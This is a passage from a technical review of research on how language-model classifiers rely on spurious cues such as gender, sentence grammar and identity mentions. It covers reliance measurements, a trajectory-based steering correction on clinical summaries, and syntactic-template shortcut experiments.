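$$\mathrm{CF}=\frac{\text{mean}\,[\,s(x')-s(x)\,]}{\text{mean}\,[\,s\mid y=1\,]-\text{mean}\,[\,s\mid y=0\,]}$$

Here s is the classifier's score, y is the label, and the edit moves the cue towards the value that usually accompanies y = 1. A CF of 0 means the edit doesn't change the score on average, and a CF of 1 means it shifts the score as much as changing the label would. The table gives the range for the most accurate classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B.

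| Label | Cue | CF, cue agrees in 90% | CF, cue agrees in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | within ±0.08 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11 to 0.25 | within ±0.08 |
| Negative product review | Negation word | 0.03 to 0.12 | within ±0.08 |
| Toxic comment (CivilComments) | Mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

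Most of the systematic reliance on the cue disappears when the classifier is trained on balanced data. The clearest case is the first-person cue, which has almost no natural connection with negative reviews. Classifiers still relied on it at least as much as on negation once the training data linked it to the label. The shortcut therefore came from the data used to fit the classifier, and the frozen model provided enough other information for the classifier to work without it.

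On CivilComments, the most accurate classifiers trained at 90% tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mention neither group. This is the least certain of the five results, because the two language models that checked the edits rejected most of the identity swaps. Changing the group named in a comment often changed what the comment claimed. Klein also used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, to review a sample of the product-review edits, but did not test them for shortcuts.

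These models were not fine-tuned on biased data, so the useful features came from their earlier training. By contrast, a new head on BERT's pretrained encoder did hardly better than guessing on MultiNLI. Klein did not test entailment, so it is not known whether a frozen generative model would do better than BERT on that task.

### Correcting predictions as the model runs

A prediction can also be corrected without fitting a new head. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's hidden states, which are the vectors passed from layer to layer. It usually requires paired examples that differ only in the cue. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) proposes a method that works without these pairs. The method reads the hidden states but changes only the scores of the answer tokens.

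They tested it on hospital discharge summaries, asking Llama 3.1 8B whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Changing one word for the patient's gender changed the answer in 25.1% of cases overall and 53.5% for hypertension. The method works as follows:

1. Apply the output layer to the hidden state at every layer, and record the *margin*, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".
2. Compare the margin at an early layer, around where the model first commits to an answer, with the margin at the last layer.
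3. If the two favour different answers, change nothing. If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, set the correction e to the early margin. If they agree on "yes" but the preference has grown less than that, set e to minus the early margin. In all other cases, change nothing.
4. Replace the margin m of the generated answer with

$$m'=m+2\alpha e$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the early margin is 0.8 and the final one 0.6. The preference for "yes" has not grown, so e is −0.8. With α = 0.5 and m = 0.6, the new margin is −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

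The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Because right answers were far more common, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. On a subset of the documents, two activation-steering methods corrected 2.0% and 11.0% of the errors, compared with 17.7% for the method. Adding the same constant to every margin did more harm than good at every strength tested, so the benefit came from deciding case by case.

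The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, and for hypertension it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender but only 4.9% of the others. Most of the inconsistency remained, however. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on biomedical text.

### A link between sentence structure and subject

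In MultiNLI, CivilComments and HANS, the cue is a word, a topic or an overlap between sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a different cue, the grammatical pattern of a question (its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech). If questions about geography usually follow one pattern, a model may use the pattern to guess what kind of answer to give. In their example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

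To control the correlation, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Facts from different domains appeared in sentences with different patterns. The wording was neutral, saying only that two things were related. They then tested each fact in its usual pattern and in a pattern from another domain:

| | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
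| Training wording, usual pattern | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Training wording, pattern from another domain | 42% | 51% | 40% |
| Antonyms inserted, usual pattern | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words inserted, usual pattern | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase of the usual wording | 53% | 75% | 84% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern came from another domain, and the largest model had the biggest drop. Replacing key words with antonyms made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the relation. But replacing them with random words of the right grammatical type lowered accuracy more than it would have if the models had relied on the pattern alone.

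The neutral wording makes it harder to call this cue spurious. If a sentence states only that Paris is related to something, its pattern is the main clue to whether the answer should be a country or, say, a genre. A model that has learned to treat the pattern as part of the question is using information that was relevant in its training data.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on two tasks from FlanV2, using prompts that replaced key words with synonyms. On sentiment classification, switching from familiar to unfamiliar patterns lowered accuracy from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. On E-SNLI, accuracy fell by 15 points for OLMo-2-7B, 31 for GPT-4o-mini, 23 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama-4-Maverick.

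These drops are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The researchers could not see which patterns the models had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Prompts that a model already gets right are likely to stay easier when words are replaced with synonyms, whether or not the model uses a shortcut. The sentiment scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick match fractions with denominators of six, eight or nine, which suggests that there were very few test prompts. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these tasks, and the study included no reasoning models.
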